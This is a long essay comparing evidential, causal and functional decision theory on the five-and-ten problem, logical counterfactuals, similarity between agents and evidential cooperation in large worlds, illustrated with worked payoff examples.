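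The best-known version of the problem, the five-and-ten problem, involves only one agent. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an agent in a deterministic universe who knows her own source code and must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose she is certain that she will take the $5. The value of taking the $10 is then undefined, and her program may assign it an arbitrary number. If that number is below 5, she takes the $5, as she predicted, so nothing she observes gives her a reason to revise her prediction.

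The essay also raises a problem about where her credences could come from. A perfect Bayesian who followed EDT would have to consider every possible world and condition on each of her actions. But those worlds include her doing the same calculation, so it never ends unless something selects a set of beliefs consistent with the choice it leads to. In the five-and-ten problem there are at least two such sets, one in which she always takes the $5 and one in which she always takes the $10. Premise 3 assumes the agent already has credences about her own actions, but for an ideal reasoner those credences depend on the decision they are meant to guide.

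In *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible*, Christiano (2018) calls this an important argument for CDT and admits he left it out of his earlier defence of EDT. A CDT agent always gets a defined answer, because she evaluates an action by imagining that something forces her to take it, whatever her program would have done. But if her program always takes the $10, she has to evaluate taking the $5 by imagining that a law of physics fails, and that failure could have effects of its own.

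EDT's defenders can reply that people usually aren't certain what they will do while they are still deciding. That is enough to make premise 3 reasonable for a person deciding whether to take part in ECL. The reply doesn't work for an ideal Bayesian agent who knows her own code, because she knows everything that follows from what she knows, including what her code outputs. She could avoid the problem only by being logically uncertain, and Finnveden's warning about logical uncertainty would then apply to her.

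*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* points out that conditional estimates can also be nonsensical for actions whose probability is just above zero. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in a million that she pays, and only because her hand might slip. Her credence that Bob pays if she does is well defined, but it reflects what she expects from Bob after an accident, when she wants to know what to expect if she decides to pay.

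### Do the repairs add anything to the credences?

One repair is random exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, whatever she thinks of it. No action then has probability zero, so all the conditional credences exist and the definition needs no further relation. But the credences' values depend on how the agent randomises. Suppose Alice and Bob are identical programs that refuse to pay, except that a random number makes each of them pay one time in a hundred. If they draw separate numbers, Bob pays with probability 0.01 whether or not Alice does, so d(B | A) is zero and both go on refusing otherwise. If they share a number, they always act alike, and d(B | A) is 1. The agent is therefore measuring whether random deviations are correlated, which may have little to do with whether deliberate choices are. She also has to take the worse action occasionally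 to keep its value defined.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses limits instead. Its agent consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including questions about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A "fully mixed" distribution gives every possible set of answers some positive probability. Under any such distribution, both bills have a positive chance of being taken, so both conditional values are defined and correct, and the agent takes the $10. The essay admits other distributions only if they are limits of fully mixed ones. It proves that at least one self-consistent distribution meets this requirement, and that the agent takes the $10 under every distribution that does. This excludes the bad solution, which is extremely unstable because the agent values taking the $10 correctly if she gives it any positive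 probability. The essay compares the method to trembling-hand perfection, which tests whether an equilibrium in a game survives when players make tiny mistakes.

This adds very little in the five-and-ten problem. Taking the $10 always yields $10, so every way of approaching the limit gives the same value. The game between Alice and Bob is different, because assuming joint refusals leads to the opposite choice from assuming lone refusals. The essay leaves open what happens when several such agents play a game together, which is the case that matters for acausal cooperation. It also concedes that its method may contain counterfactuals of a kind, namely the nearby situations in which the agent takes the worse action with a very small probability.

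Another option is to state the missing values outright. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper about learning among several agents, describes a dependency equilibrium as a joint distribution together with a "conditional completion", which specifies what to expect from the other players after an action that has probability zero. The completion is needed because the joint distribution doesn't determine those expectations. A defender of EDT can answer that the completion is still a set of credences, and that an agent can have conditional credences that aren't ratios of probabilities. On that view, evidential dependence still depends only on credences, but premise 2 is false for actions of probability zero. A completion under which Bob copies Alice's refusal is as consistent with her other beliefs as one under which he pays anyway.

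*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lists two older solutions that depart further from conditioning. One is to imagine the action as forced, as CDT does. The other is to reason within mathematical models in which a false statement about the agent's output is true. Both get a value from counterfactuals, which the definability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same distinction between the two kinds of action appears in an argument about betting. *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a bookmaker who offers an agent a series of bets that each look good to her when she accepts them but lose her money overall. The bookmaker can do this when the agent's counterfactual estimate of an action's value differs from her evidential one, so the essay concludes that the two estimates should be equal under every theory of counterfactuals, not only CDT. But the argument covers only actions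 that the agent takes with positive probability, and the amount she can lose shrinks in proportion to that probability. If an action has probability zero, she can hold any estimate of its value without losing money.

Even when every action has positive probability, an updateless agent's credences don't determine what she should condition on. *Conditioning on conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017) explains that such an agent wants to ignore what she has observed and still condition on taking a particular action in response to it, and that it isn't obvious what this means. Suppose Alice will see either a red or a green light, each with probability 0.5, and thinks that she will pay with probability 0.2 if it is red. She wants to evaluate the rule "if the light is red, I pay". She could read this as "either the light is green or I pay", which has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But conditioning on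 that statement raises her credence in a green light from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, although adopting a rule about red lights shouldn't make a green light more likely. She needs another reading of the rule, and her prior doesn't determine which one.

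## What counterfactuals does functional decision theory need, and how far have they been specified?

Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on logical counterfactuals, because an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if her decision procedure gave an output that it doesn't actually give. FDT's defenders agree that exact copies of the procedure would then give the same output. Nobody has a general method for working out what else would change, so whoever analyses a decision problem has to stipulate it.

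### A program and its false output

An FDT agent considers her copy's action changing along with her own by supposing that the procedure they share gives a different output. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, this is mathematically impossible, because a function's output for a given input is fixed, like the sum of two numbers. Philosophers call claims about what would follow from an impossibility counterpossibles.

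A program D multiplies two numbers and outputs "pay" if the product is above 400 and "refuse" otherwise. Alice and Bob both run D on 17 and 24, and it outputs "pay" because the product is 408. For D to output "refuse" on these numbers, either 17 × 24 would have to differ from 408, or 408 would have to not be above 400, or D would need a different rule, which would make it a different program. Supposing that D outputs "refuse" without any of these changes is a contradiction. A fault could make Alice's machine output "refuse" without any contradiction, but it would give her no reason to expect the same fault in Bob's machine.

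FDT needs some facts to change along with D's output and others to stay as they are:

| Actual fact | If D output "refuse" for 17 and 24 |
|---|---|
| Bob's copy of D outputs "pay" for the same numbers | has to change, or Alice gets no reason to cooperate |
| A program that multiplies in the opposite order and then applies D's rule outputs "pay" | should change, because it computes the same function |
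| A shop charges $408 for 24 items at $17 each | should stay, because the bill doesn't depend on D |
| A program like D with a threshold of 405 outputs "pay" | unclear |
| D outputs "pay" for 17 and 25 | unclear |

An FDT agent gets the first three answers from her graph. One arrow runs from the product to D's output, and others run from D's output to Alice's and Bob's actions. She cuts the arrow into D's output, sets the output to "refuse" and follows the remaining arrows, so Alice and Bob both refuse and the shop's bill stays at $408.

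She could also draw a second graph, equally consistent with the arithmetic, that has one node for Alice's run of D and another for Bob's, with an arrow from the product to each. Changing Alice's node would leave Bob's unchanged, so FDT would recommend the same choice as causal decision theory (CDT). FDT's defenders exclude this graph by requiring a single node for each function, which is reasonable for exact copies but doesn't help with the cases in the last two rows of the table.

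Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an agent could avoid the impossible supposition by asking "What if I used a different decision function?" In this variant, which they call FDT′, she works out how well she would do with each function on a list and imitates the best. Her actual function, which searches the list, isn't on it.

They test the variant on Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied her actual function. If she merely imagines using "always take one box" instead, the prediction doesn't change, and taking one box costs her $1,000. For the prediction to change, she has to imagine that the predictor expected her actual function to behave like the one on the list. She then needs to know what would be true if her actual function behaved differently, which is the question she was trying to avoid.

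### What the authors of FDT concede

Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's "main drawback" compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of the counterfactuals it needs. Ideally, they would use an operator called "true", which would take a logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which the sentence holds. The agent could then ask how likely one mathematical conjecture would be if another were false. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define this operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing how a change in one logical fact affects everything else.

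CDT also takes its graph as given, but they accept that CDT has firmer foundations. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, whereas nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this gap perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

They still consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent's task is also narrower, because she only needs to know how things like a prediction of her action would change if her procedure's output changed.

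The comparison with mathematicians gives FDT limited support, because mathematicians revise their other beliefs to fit what they suppose. A mathematician who hadn't multiplied 17 by 24 and supposed that D outputs "refuse" would infer that the product is at most 400. FDT requires Alice to hold the product fixed and change only what depends on D. Mathematical practice shows that people can reason about logical facts they are uncertain of, but it contains no rule for holding some of those facts fixed.

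Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT also lacks a theory of similarity between algorithms, but they don't think these gaps affect the problems in their own paper. They argue that all instances of one function will change together whatever the right theory turns out to be, and that this is enough for an FDT agent to work out what depends on what.

One of those problems, Psychopath Button, is less clear than this suggests. In this problem, which comes from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

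Soares and Levinstein draw an arrow from the output of the agent's algorithm to whether she is a psychopath, on the grounds that psychopaths are people who would act in certain ways. She therefore doesn't press the button, because she reasons that she would be a psychopath if she did. But they admit that the case can be modeled in several ways. In another model, psychopathy partly controls her action and her algorithm doesn't determine whether she is a psychopath, so she can't reason this way. The rule that copies change together isn't enough to determine which model is right.

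### The critics' objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published parts of his report. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018), he says that as far as he knows, there are no good models of what it is to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians appear to do this in proofs by contradiction, such as when they assume that there is a largest prime number and derive an absurdity. But they accept whatever follows from the assumption, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked like this, supposing that D outputs "refuse" would imply both that Bob refuses and that he pays.

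His next worry is that supposing D outputs "refuse" would make Alice's probabilities incoherent. Under that supposition, she should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, or she could hardly calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic and D's rule together imply that D outputs "pay". She would be certain of some premises and certain that their consequence is false, which the standard axioms of probability forbid. Schwarz points out that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the FDT paper that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT too. The theorem derives expected utility maximisation from constraints on an agent's preferences and beliefs, and it assumes that her probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something.

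Schwarz also asks how far the supposition extends. People understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But the supposition that FDT has a different output for a certain problem isn't limited to any time or place, and it may affect FDT's outputs for other problems. If D's output for 17 and 24 changes, does its output for 17 and 25 change too? If so, an agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem.

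He illustrates how far the supposition reaches with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. His decision can't affect whether he was born, but the supposition changes his father's decision along with his own.

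The philosopher William MacAskill objects that FDT's advice is indeterminate without an account of its counterfactuals. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), he describes a predictor who runs no one's algorithm and knows only that Scottish people tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take both. The prediction might still be said to depend subjunctively on the agent's choice, but nobody can check that claim until FDT's defenders explain what such dependence is. He therefore calls FDT a "promissory note" rather than a new decision theory. Abram Demski, who is sympathetic to FDT, suggested to him that it could recommend taking both boxes in such cases, but MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its original motivation. He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process is running.

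MacAskill adds that the most plausible way to specify the counterfactuals gives the wrong results. If he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, its laws of nature are radically different, because those laws rely on mathematics. That world might have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. An agent who compared her options by imagining such worlds would learn nothing about which option is better.

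FDT's defenders can answer this last point because they don't need closest worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the scenarios an agent imagines as mental tools, like notes on scratch paper, which may leave out almost everything and don't have to correspond to a possible world. Alice can write "D outputs 'refuse', so Bob refuses" without working out what happens to atoms. This is a fair reply to the claim that she must imagine a valueless world, but it doesn't specify which notes she should write, so MacAskill's charge of indeterminacy still stands.

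### Kocurek's two readings of "my decision algorithm"

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek thinks critics have overstated the problem. He favours CDT, but for the sake of argument he accepts the verdicts of FDT's defenders about particular cases. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024), he points out that "if my decision algorithm had a different output" has two readings. On the *de re* reading, "my decision algorithm" refers to the particular function the agent actually uses, and the supposition is impossible. On the *de dicto* reading, it means whichever function she uses. She could have used a different one, so the supposition is an ordinary possibility. Schwarz similarly asks why an FDT agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the action in question.

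Kocurek argues that only the *de dicto* reading makes sense for most people, since they don't know which algorithm they use. The two readings are equivalent only if some modest assumptions hold and the agent satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness, which requires her to be certain that she would still use the same algorithm even if its output were different. A person might become certain of this after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming completely convinced of a decision theory. Such certainty is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, which is the kind of agent FDT's developers originally had in mind. For such agents, he accepts that FDT must handle counterpossibles directly.

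The *de dicto* reading resembles the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, but it can handle a predictor who examines the agent, because if Alice had used a different algorithm, the predictor would have found that one. In the examples for which Kocurek says this reading is enough, every non-causal link that FDT relies on runs through a predictor. The reading has more trouble with acausal cooperation between copies. If Alice had used a different algorithm, Bob, on the other side of the universe, would presumably still have used his own. The *de dicto* supposition therefore gives her no reason to expect him to act differently, unless she also supposes that he would have used whatever algorithm she did. The impossible supposition avoids this problem because it is about the one function that both of them compute.

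Kocurek also responds to Schwarz's worry about probabilities. He separates the logical words an agent thinks with from those a theorist uses to describe her. For example, an intuitionist logician doesn't accept every sentence of the form "A or not A". A theorist who accepts classical logic can report that she is less than certain of such a sentence, as she understands "not", without breaking any axiom of probability, because the axioms use the theorist's "not". In the same way, an agent can be certain of a contradiction in her own language while her probabilities obey the axioms in the theorist's language.

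This also suggests a way to evaluate counterpossibles. Kocurek proposes that to suppose something impossible is to reinterpret the words that state it so that they come out true. The agent looks at pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the supposition true, and checks whether they also make the conclusion true, so she never has to imagine an impossible world.

The program D shows how much this leaves open. On one interpretation, "D" names a program whose threshold is 410. D and any copy of it then output "refuse" for 17 and 24. The shop still charges $408, and the program with a threshold of 405 still outputs "pay". On another interpretation, "17 × 24" names the number 398. D again outputs "refuse", but the shop charges $398, and the program with a threshold of 405 also outputs "refuse". FDT needs something like the first interpretation.

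Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable and that he hasn't given a complete theory. He suggests that there may be no universal method, and that artificial agents could learn which graphs or orderings of worlds bring them the most utility in typical situations. His paper shows that the supposition need not be incoherent, which answers part of Schwarz's objection, but it doesn't yet give an FDT agent a way to work out which facts depend on which others.

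### Three sources for a logical causal graph

*Operationalizing FDT* contains a more direct attempt to build the missing graph. Its author thinks that some logical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the fact that an agent's algorithm takes one box causes the predictor to fill that box, and not the other way round. The author hopes to define the direction of causation through conditional independence, as researchers do for ordinary causal graphs. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. For instance, once you know the output of D, Alice's action tells you nothing more about Bob's.

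Conditional independence doesn't always determine which way the arrows point. "X causes Y, which causes Z" and "Z causes Y, which causes X" imply the same thing, that X and Z are independent given Y. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities and still give different results when an agent intervenes. It predicts that real graphs will be so rich that some further relation will usually reveal the direction. The essay also describes three possible sources for these relations.

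**The agent's own world model.** An agent with limited computing power has to act before she has worked everything out, so her model of the world should include joint probabilities for logical facts. She could read the conditional independences off those probabilities. This works only for facts she doesn't yet know. Once she is certain that D outputs "pay" and that Bob pays, both have probability 1, and her probabilities no longer show any dependence between them. To recover it, she would have to forget what she knows or return to an earlier state of mind. The author suggests only rough practical methods for this, such as restoring an earlier state or erasing particular arguments.

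**A logical inductor** is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them step by step as it deduces more. Because the steps are numbered, "returning to an earlier state" has a definite meaning. But *Operationalizing FDT* gives no rule for choosing the step, and the choice could matter. At an early step, the inductor may not have deduced that D and the program that multiplies in the opposite order always agree, and by a later step it may already have deduced both outputs. There might be no single step at which it has deduced how all the facts in a graph are related but not the facts themselves.

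**Information shared between arguments.** On this proposal, two facts are dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate proofs combined. The proofs that D and the opposite-order program output "pay" share a step, because both have to establish that 17 × 24 is above 400. People are often confident of a statement without having a proof, so *Operationalizing FDT* suggests extending the idea to heuristic arguments, which support a statement without proving it. The main advantage of this measure is that an agent can use it for facts she already knows. *Operationalizing FDT* adds that the resulting graphs should still be checked against intuitions about logical causation.

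A reader of the essay asked whether this measure can detect negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. Another commenter correctly replied that a proof of one statement can never make it harder to prove a second. This reveals a limit of the measure, which compares proofs of facts that actually hold. It can indicate that two outputs are connected, but not what one would be if the other were different. An agent still needs to get probabilities from somewhere else to calculate expected utilities.

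The author's best formulation combines these ideas. The agent writes down an intuitive guess at the graph, checks whether her probabilities have the conditional independences it implies, and revises the graph until they do. For facts she already knows too well, she rewinds her world model or uses the measure of shared information. Finally, she intervenes on the graph, and the author compares four methods for doing this.

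*Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that a proper formalisation would eliminate the initial guess. The later checks can reject a bad guess, but they can't choose between two graphs that both pass. The first two sources also start with joint probabilities for logical facts. These give an agent the conditional credences that evidential decision theory (EDT) uses, if every action she considers has positive probability. She needs the graph only if she wants to do something other than condition on her action.

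### Does every decision theory need such counterfactuals?

FDT's defenders can reply that nobody avoids this problem. Suppose the universe is a mathematical structure, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. If Alice in fact pays, "Alice refuses" is a false statement about that structure, and therefore a mathematical falsehood. A causal decision theorist who asks what would happen if Alice refused is then supposing something just as impossible as a false output of D. The theorist could deny Tegmark's hypothesis, but it would be strange if people had to do that before making decisions. If physical counterfactuals turn out to be mathematical ones, CDT also depends on an unfinished theory of them. MacAskill is in a weak position to reject this reply, since his own objection relies on a close connection between mathematics and the laws of nature.

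However, the reply needs more than the premise that physics is mathematics, as a defender of FDT who made the reply has since accepted. A mathematical description of a system can include well-defined interventions. For example, suppose a system starts at 1 and doubles at every step, giving 1, 2, 4, 8. If something changed the third number to 5, the fourth would be 10. We can work this out without supposing that 2 × 2 = 5, because we are considering a sequence in which the rule fails once. Causal counterfactuals of this kind have their own problems, since a broken law may have consequences, but they aren't contradictory.

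The example also suggests that the impossibility of the supposition is less of an obstacle for FDT than the lack of an account of what depends on a function. If Alice had a list of every place in the universe where D runs, she could imagine changing the output at all of them at once. This intervention would be as well defined as the causal one, and 17 × 24 could remain 408. But she has no rule for compiling the list, which would have to cover copies, near-copies, and predictors who reason about D without running it.

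CDT has related difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a deterministic agent can take only one action, just as a function can have only one output for a given input. Anyone who denies for this reason that FDT agents control their function's output should also deny that CDT agents control their actions.

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a case in which someone runs three simulations of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances, and each run can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two runs press it and loses $1 if exactly one does. A CDT agent who expects the other runs not to press won't press either, to avoid losing the dollar. But identical deterministic runs can't differ, so it is logically impossible for exactly one to press. The author concedes that FDT also considers impossible scenarios but finds its choice of them more reasonable than CDT's.

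Learning a causal graph might not always be easier than learning a logical one. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would see the simulation's moves match its own every time. It might conclude that it controls the simulation long before it discovers that the two run on unconnected computers. Standard methods of causal inference could therefore produce something like FDT's graph, but only by mistaking a logical connection for a physical one, which is a poor basis for a theory of logical dependence.

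These arguments narrow the gap between FDT and CDT, but they have less force against EDT, because an EDT agent conditions on her action instead of intervening. Suppose Alice follows EDT, knows that her action will be D's output, and hasn't yet multiplied 17 by 24. Her credence that the product is above 400 is 0.6. Conditional on refusing, she is certain that the product is at most 400, that Bob's copy refuses, and that the program with a threshold of 405 refuses too. Since 17 × 25 is 17 more than 17 × 24, it would be at most 417, and her other credences determine how likely D is to output "pay" for those numbers. She can therefore fill in every row of the table without deciding which facts depend on which.

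EDT avoids specifying logical counterfactuals by updating every belief that Alice's credences connect to her action, including her belief about the shop's bill. Conditional on refusing, she is certain that the bill is no more than $400. If she has to pay it, she counts a lower bill as a reason to refuse, which an FDT agent would regard as a mistake.

But once Alice has done the multiplication, she is certain that she won't refuse, so her credences conditional on refusing are undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same problem with an evidential version of FDT. They say they have no formal definition of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences, so they use the graph instead. A defender of EDT would have to define the missing credences in some other way, or show that no agent that a computer could run is ever certain that it won't take one of its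 options.

The reply that every theory shares the difficulty is therefore only partly true of EDT. An agent who hasn't worked out her own choice needs reasonable probabilities for undecided mathematical statements, and logical inductors are a substantial step towards providing them. Conditioning a logical inductor on an agent's possible actions gives an evidential conditional, which agrees with FDT's verdicts in some problems but not in general. FDT needs probabilities like these too, as well as an account of which logical facts depend on which.

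## How does each account treat agents who are similar but not copies?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats similar agents the same way as copies, because perceived influence, d(B | A), can take any value from 0 to 1. Functional decision theory (FDT) also needs a criterion for when two similar agents count as running the same procedure, and its defenders haven't settled on one. This difference is very important for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which needs trading partners who aren't exact copies, because an agent's exact copies share her values and so have nothing to trade with her.

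### Two agents with one routine in common

Alice and Bob can again each pay $1 to give the other $3. Both learned to think about such offers from the same teacher, so both run the same mental routine, R, which outputs either "pay" or "refuse". Each follows R with probability 0.8 and otherwise acts on a whim, with paying and refusing equally likely. Alice doesn't yet know what R will output and considers both outputs equally likely.

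If R outputs "pay", each of them pays with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and if it outputs "refuse", each pays with probability 0.1. If Alice pays, she is therefore 90% confident that R output "pay". Her credence that Bob pays is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if she pays and 0.18 if she refuses. So d(B | A) is 0.64, paying is worth 3 × 0.64 − 1 = $0.92 more than refusing, and an EDT agent pays.

Whether an FDT agent should pay depends on what she takes herself to be setting. If she is setting the output of R, then "pay" means that each of them pays with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.9 × $3 − 0.9 × $1 = $1.80 to her. "Refuse" is worth $0.20 by the same calculation, so R should output "pay". If she is instead setting the output of her whole procedure, including her whims, she cuts the arrow from R to that output. Bob's choice then doesn't change, so paying only costs her $1.

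The definition of FDT favours R, since a whim isn't part of a decision procedure. The boundary is harder to draw when temperament affects how someone weighs reasons, as it often does in people. Even an FDT agent who sets R can disagree with an EDT agent. If Alice and Bob each followed R only half the time, d(B | A) would be 0.25 and an EDT agent would refuse, but an FDT agent would still do better by $1 if R output "pay". The EDT agent's evidence about Bob is weakened by her own temperament as well as his. She would get the FDT agent's figures if she counted R's output, rather than her payment, as her choice.

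Alice might instead be unsure whether Bob uses her procedure. Suppose her credence that he does is 0.64, and she takes his choice to be independent of hers if he doesn't. An FDT agent then expects to gain 0.64 × $3 − $1 = $0.92 by paying, as does an EDT agent with the same beliefs. This is the simplest way to extend FDT to partial similarity, but it works only while she is unsure. Suppose she reads both programs and finds that hers pays when the product of two whole numbers is above 400, while his pays when it is above 405. The two functions disagree only about products from 401 to 405, but they are still different functions. Her credence that they are the same therefore drops to zero, and strictly speaking FDT no longer gives her a reason to pay.

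Alice can sometimes prove that her program and Bob's give the same output even though the two agents differ. If Bob's program is a translation of hers into another programming language, and he sits in a blue room while she sits in a red one, she may be able to prove that neither the language nor the colour changes the output. She can then infer his output from hers. She can't prove in general that the programs with thresholds of 400 and 405 agree, because their outputs sometimes differ.

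The remaining possibility is a theory of degrees of similarity, which Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT lacks. It would give a number s for how far Bob's output would change along with Alice's, and she would pay if s were above 1/3. But s is hard to define, because the close agreement between the two programs doesn't determine what his would output if hers output "refuse" for a product of 408. Alice could measure how strongly one output indicates the other, but that would be her conditional credence again, which FDT was meant to replace.

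| How Alice treats the link | Gain from "pay" over "refuse" |
|---|---|
| EDT, conditioning on her own payment | $0.92 |
| FDT, setting the shared routine R | $1.60 |
| FDT, setting her whole procedure | −$1.00 |
| FDT, credence 0.64 that Bob runs her function | $0.92 |
| FDT, degree of similarity s | 3s − 1 dollars |

### Adding up weak links

Weak correlations with many agents can together give an EDT agent enough reason to cooperate, as in Oesterheld's argument for ECL. Suppose a million distant agents face the same kind of choice as Alice. She gives up 1 unit of what she values if she helps, each distant agent who helps produces 0.001 units for her, and her perceived influence on each of them is only 0.01. If she helps, she expects 10,000 more of them to help, which gives her 10 units. Helping would be worthwhile at any influence above 0.001.

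An influence of 0.01 can stand for quite different beliefs:

- Alice's choice makes each agent one percentage point more likely to help.
- Her choice settles what about 1% of the agents do, independently of one another, and she can't tell which ones.
- There is a 1% chance that all million agents do whatever she does, and a 99% chance that none of them is connected to her.

The expected number of extra helpers is 10,000 in each case, so an EDT agent treats the two cases alike. If the links are independent, she can be almost certain that her choice settles what between 9,500 and 10,500 of the others do. If the links all hold or all fail together, she will probably give up her unit for nothing. People who distrust bets on small chances of huge gains have a reason to object to ECL only if they think the links hold or fail together.

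An FDT agent can add up helpers too, but she first has to know which agents to count. If 100 of the million compute exactly the same function as she does, and she has no theory that covers the rest, she can rely on a gain of only 0.1 units, which is less than what she gives up by helping.

### The same credences from a shared upbringing

Now suppose that Alice and Bob share no routine, because Alice decides by calculating and Bob by habit. But they grew up in the same children's home, whose staff encouraged either generosity or thrift, and neither remembers which. Alice considers the two equally likely. A generous upbringing makes each of them pay with probability 0.9, and a thrifty one makes each pay with probability 0.1. Their choices are independent given the upbringing.

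Alice's credence that Bob pays is again 0.82 if she pays and 0.18 if she refuses. An EDT agent therefore pays, for the same expected gain of $0.92. An FDT agent refuses and saves her dollar, because neither Bob's habits nor how the staff treated the children depends on the output of her procedure.

A defender of EDT can point out that people in Alice's position who pay end up with 0.82 × $3 − $1 = $1.46 on average, while those who refuse end up with $0.54. Alice knows nothing that sets her apart from them. A defender of FDT replies that the payers do better because more of them had a generous upbringing, which Alice can't acquire by paying. Whatever she does, Bob pays with probability 0.9 if her upbringing was generous and 0.1 if it was thrifty, so refusing leaves her $1 better off either way.

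A defender of EDT can reply that the same argument would imply that R should output "refuse", a conclusion the FDT agent doesn't draw. R's output is also a settled fact, and given either output, Bob's probability of paying is the same whatever Alice's whims make her do. The FDT agent's reason for treating the cases differently is that she is deciding R's output, whereas nobody decides their upbringing. The main question is whether this difference should matter to Alice when all her credences about the two choices are the same.

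The theories agree again if Alice can detect the effect of her upbringing before she chooses. Suppose her upbringing affects her choice only through an inclination to pay or refuse, and she notices which inclination she has. That inclination already gives her the relevant evidence about her upbringing, so her choice gives her no more evidence about Bob. Her d(B | A) falls to zero, and an EDT agent also refuses. The theories disagree only when her upbringing affects her choice in ways she can't observe.

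Similarity between real agents usually has more than one source. If 0.30 of Alice's influence of 0.64 came from the chance that Bob runs her function and 0.34 came from their upbringing, an EDT agent would use 0.64 and pay. An FDT agent would use 0.30, calculate a loss of 10 cents and refuse. The FDT agent has to work out how much of the correlation comes from each source, which in practice may be much harder than estimating its total size.

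### Influence that runs one way

Each agent's perceived influence depends on her own credences, so Alice can see herself as influencing Bob while Bob sees himself as having no influence on Alice. Finnveden gives an example in which neither need be mistaken. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, and before deciding, each learns whether that person paid. To start, one person chosen at random receives a random report. Alice usually knows what Carol did, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about Carol's. She has learned nothing about Bob's choice, so hers is still evidence about his. Everyone therefore perceives a good deal of influence on the person to their left and little on the person to their right.

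Finnveden then works through a simpler case with the influences given as numbers. Each of the three can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, or $2 to send $3 to both. Alice's perceived influence on Bob is 0.5, as is Bob's on Carol and Carol's on Alice. In the opposite direction, all the influences are zero. (Finnveden's list of these values contains a slip, giving d(C | A) twice and leaving out d(C | B).)

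Alice does better by sending money to Carol, who can influence her, than to Bob, whom she can influence. If she sends it to Carol, Bob's matching action is to send money to the person who influences him, which is Alice, so she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. Sending it to Bob would lose her $1 and get her nothing, because his matching action is to send money to Carol. Each of them therefore helps the person who can influence them, and if all three do so, each ends up $2 ahead. Finnveden compares this to a market, where someone who thinks she can influence you is like a customer who wants to buy your goods.

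The result depends on matching the actions by role. If Alice's sending money to Carol were evidence that Bob also sends money to Carol, Alice would gain nothing from it. Finnveden acknowledges in *Asymmetric ECL* that it isn't always clear which actions are analogous when agents face different decisions. Alice's credences about what Bob does with each of his buttons would settle this for her, but a modeller has to say what they should be.

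The circle also has to be closed. If Carol had no influence on Alice, Carol would have no reason to send money to Bob. If Bob knew this, he would have no reason to send money to Alice, and Alice would then have no reason to send money to Carol. The smallest closed circle is two agents who influence each other, though Finnveden says an infinite line would also work.

He also lets the three buy information for 10 cents an item. Fact *a* determines whether Alice has complete influence on Bob or none, with equal odds, like the proposition in his two-person example. Fact *c* does the same for Carol's influence on Alice. Each agent commits to a policy in advance, and Alice's policy is evidence that Bob adopts the matching one.

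| Alice's policy | Expected payment | Expected receipts due to her policy | Cost of information | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | none | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice influences Bob (*a*) | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences Alice (*c*) | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

It is a bad idea for Alice to check her own influence on Bob, because Bob then checks his influence on Carol and half the time sends Alice nothing. If Alice instead checks Carol's influence on her, Bob checks Alice's influence on him, so he sends her something in exactly the cases where her policy affects what he does. An EDT agent therefore wants to know who can influence her.

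A commenter on a list of objections to ECL, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, observes that learning a lot about the other party seems good for classic acausal trade but bad for ECL, and suspects that the two involve different kinds of information. Finnveden's examples help explain the difference: learning what another agent chose removes Alice's influence on that agent, while learning who influences whom lets her cooperate more profitably.

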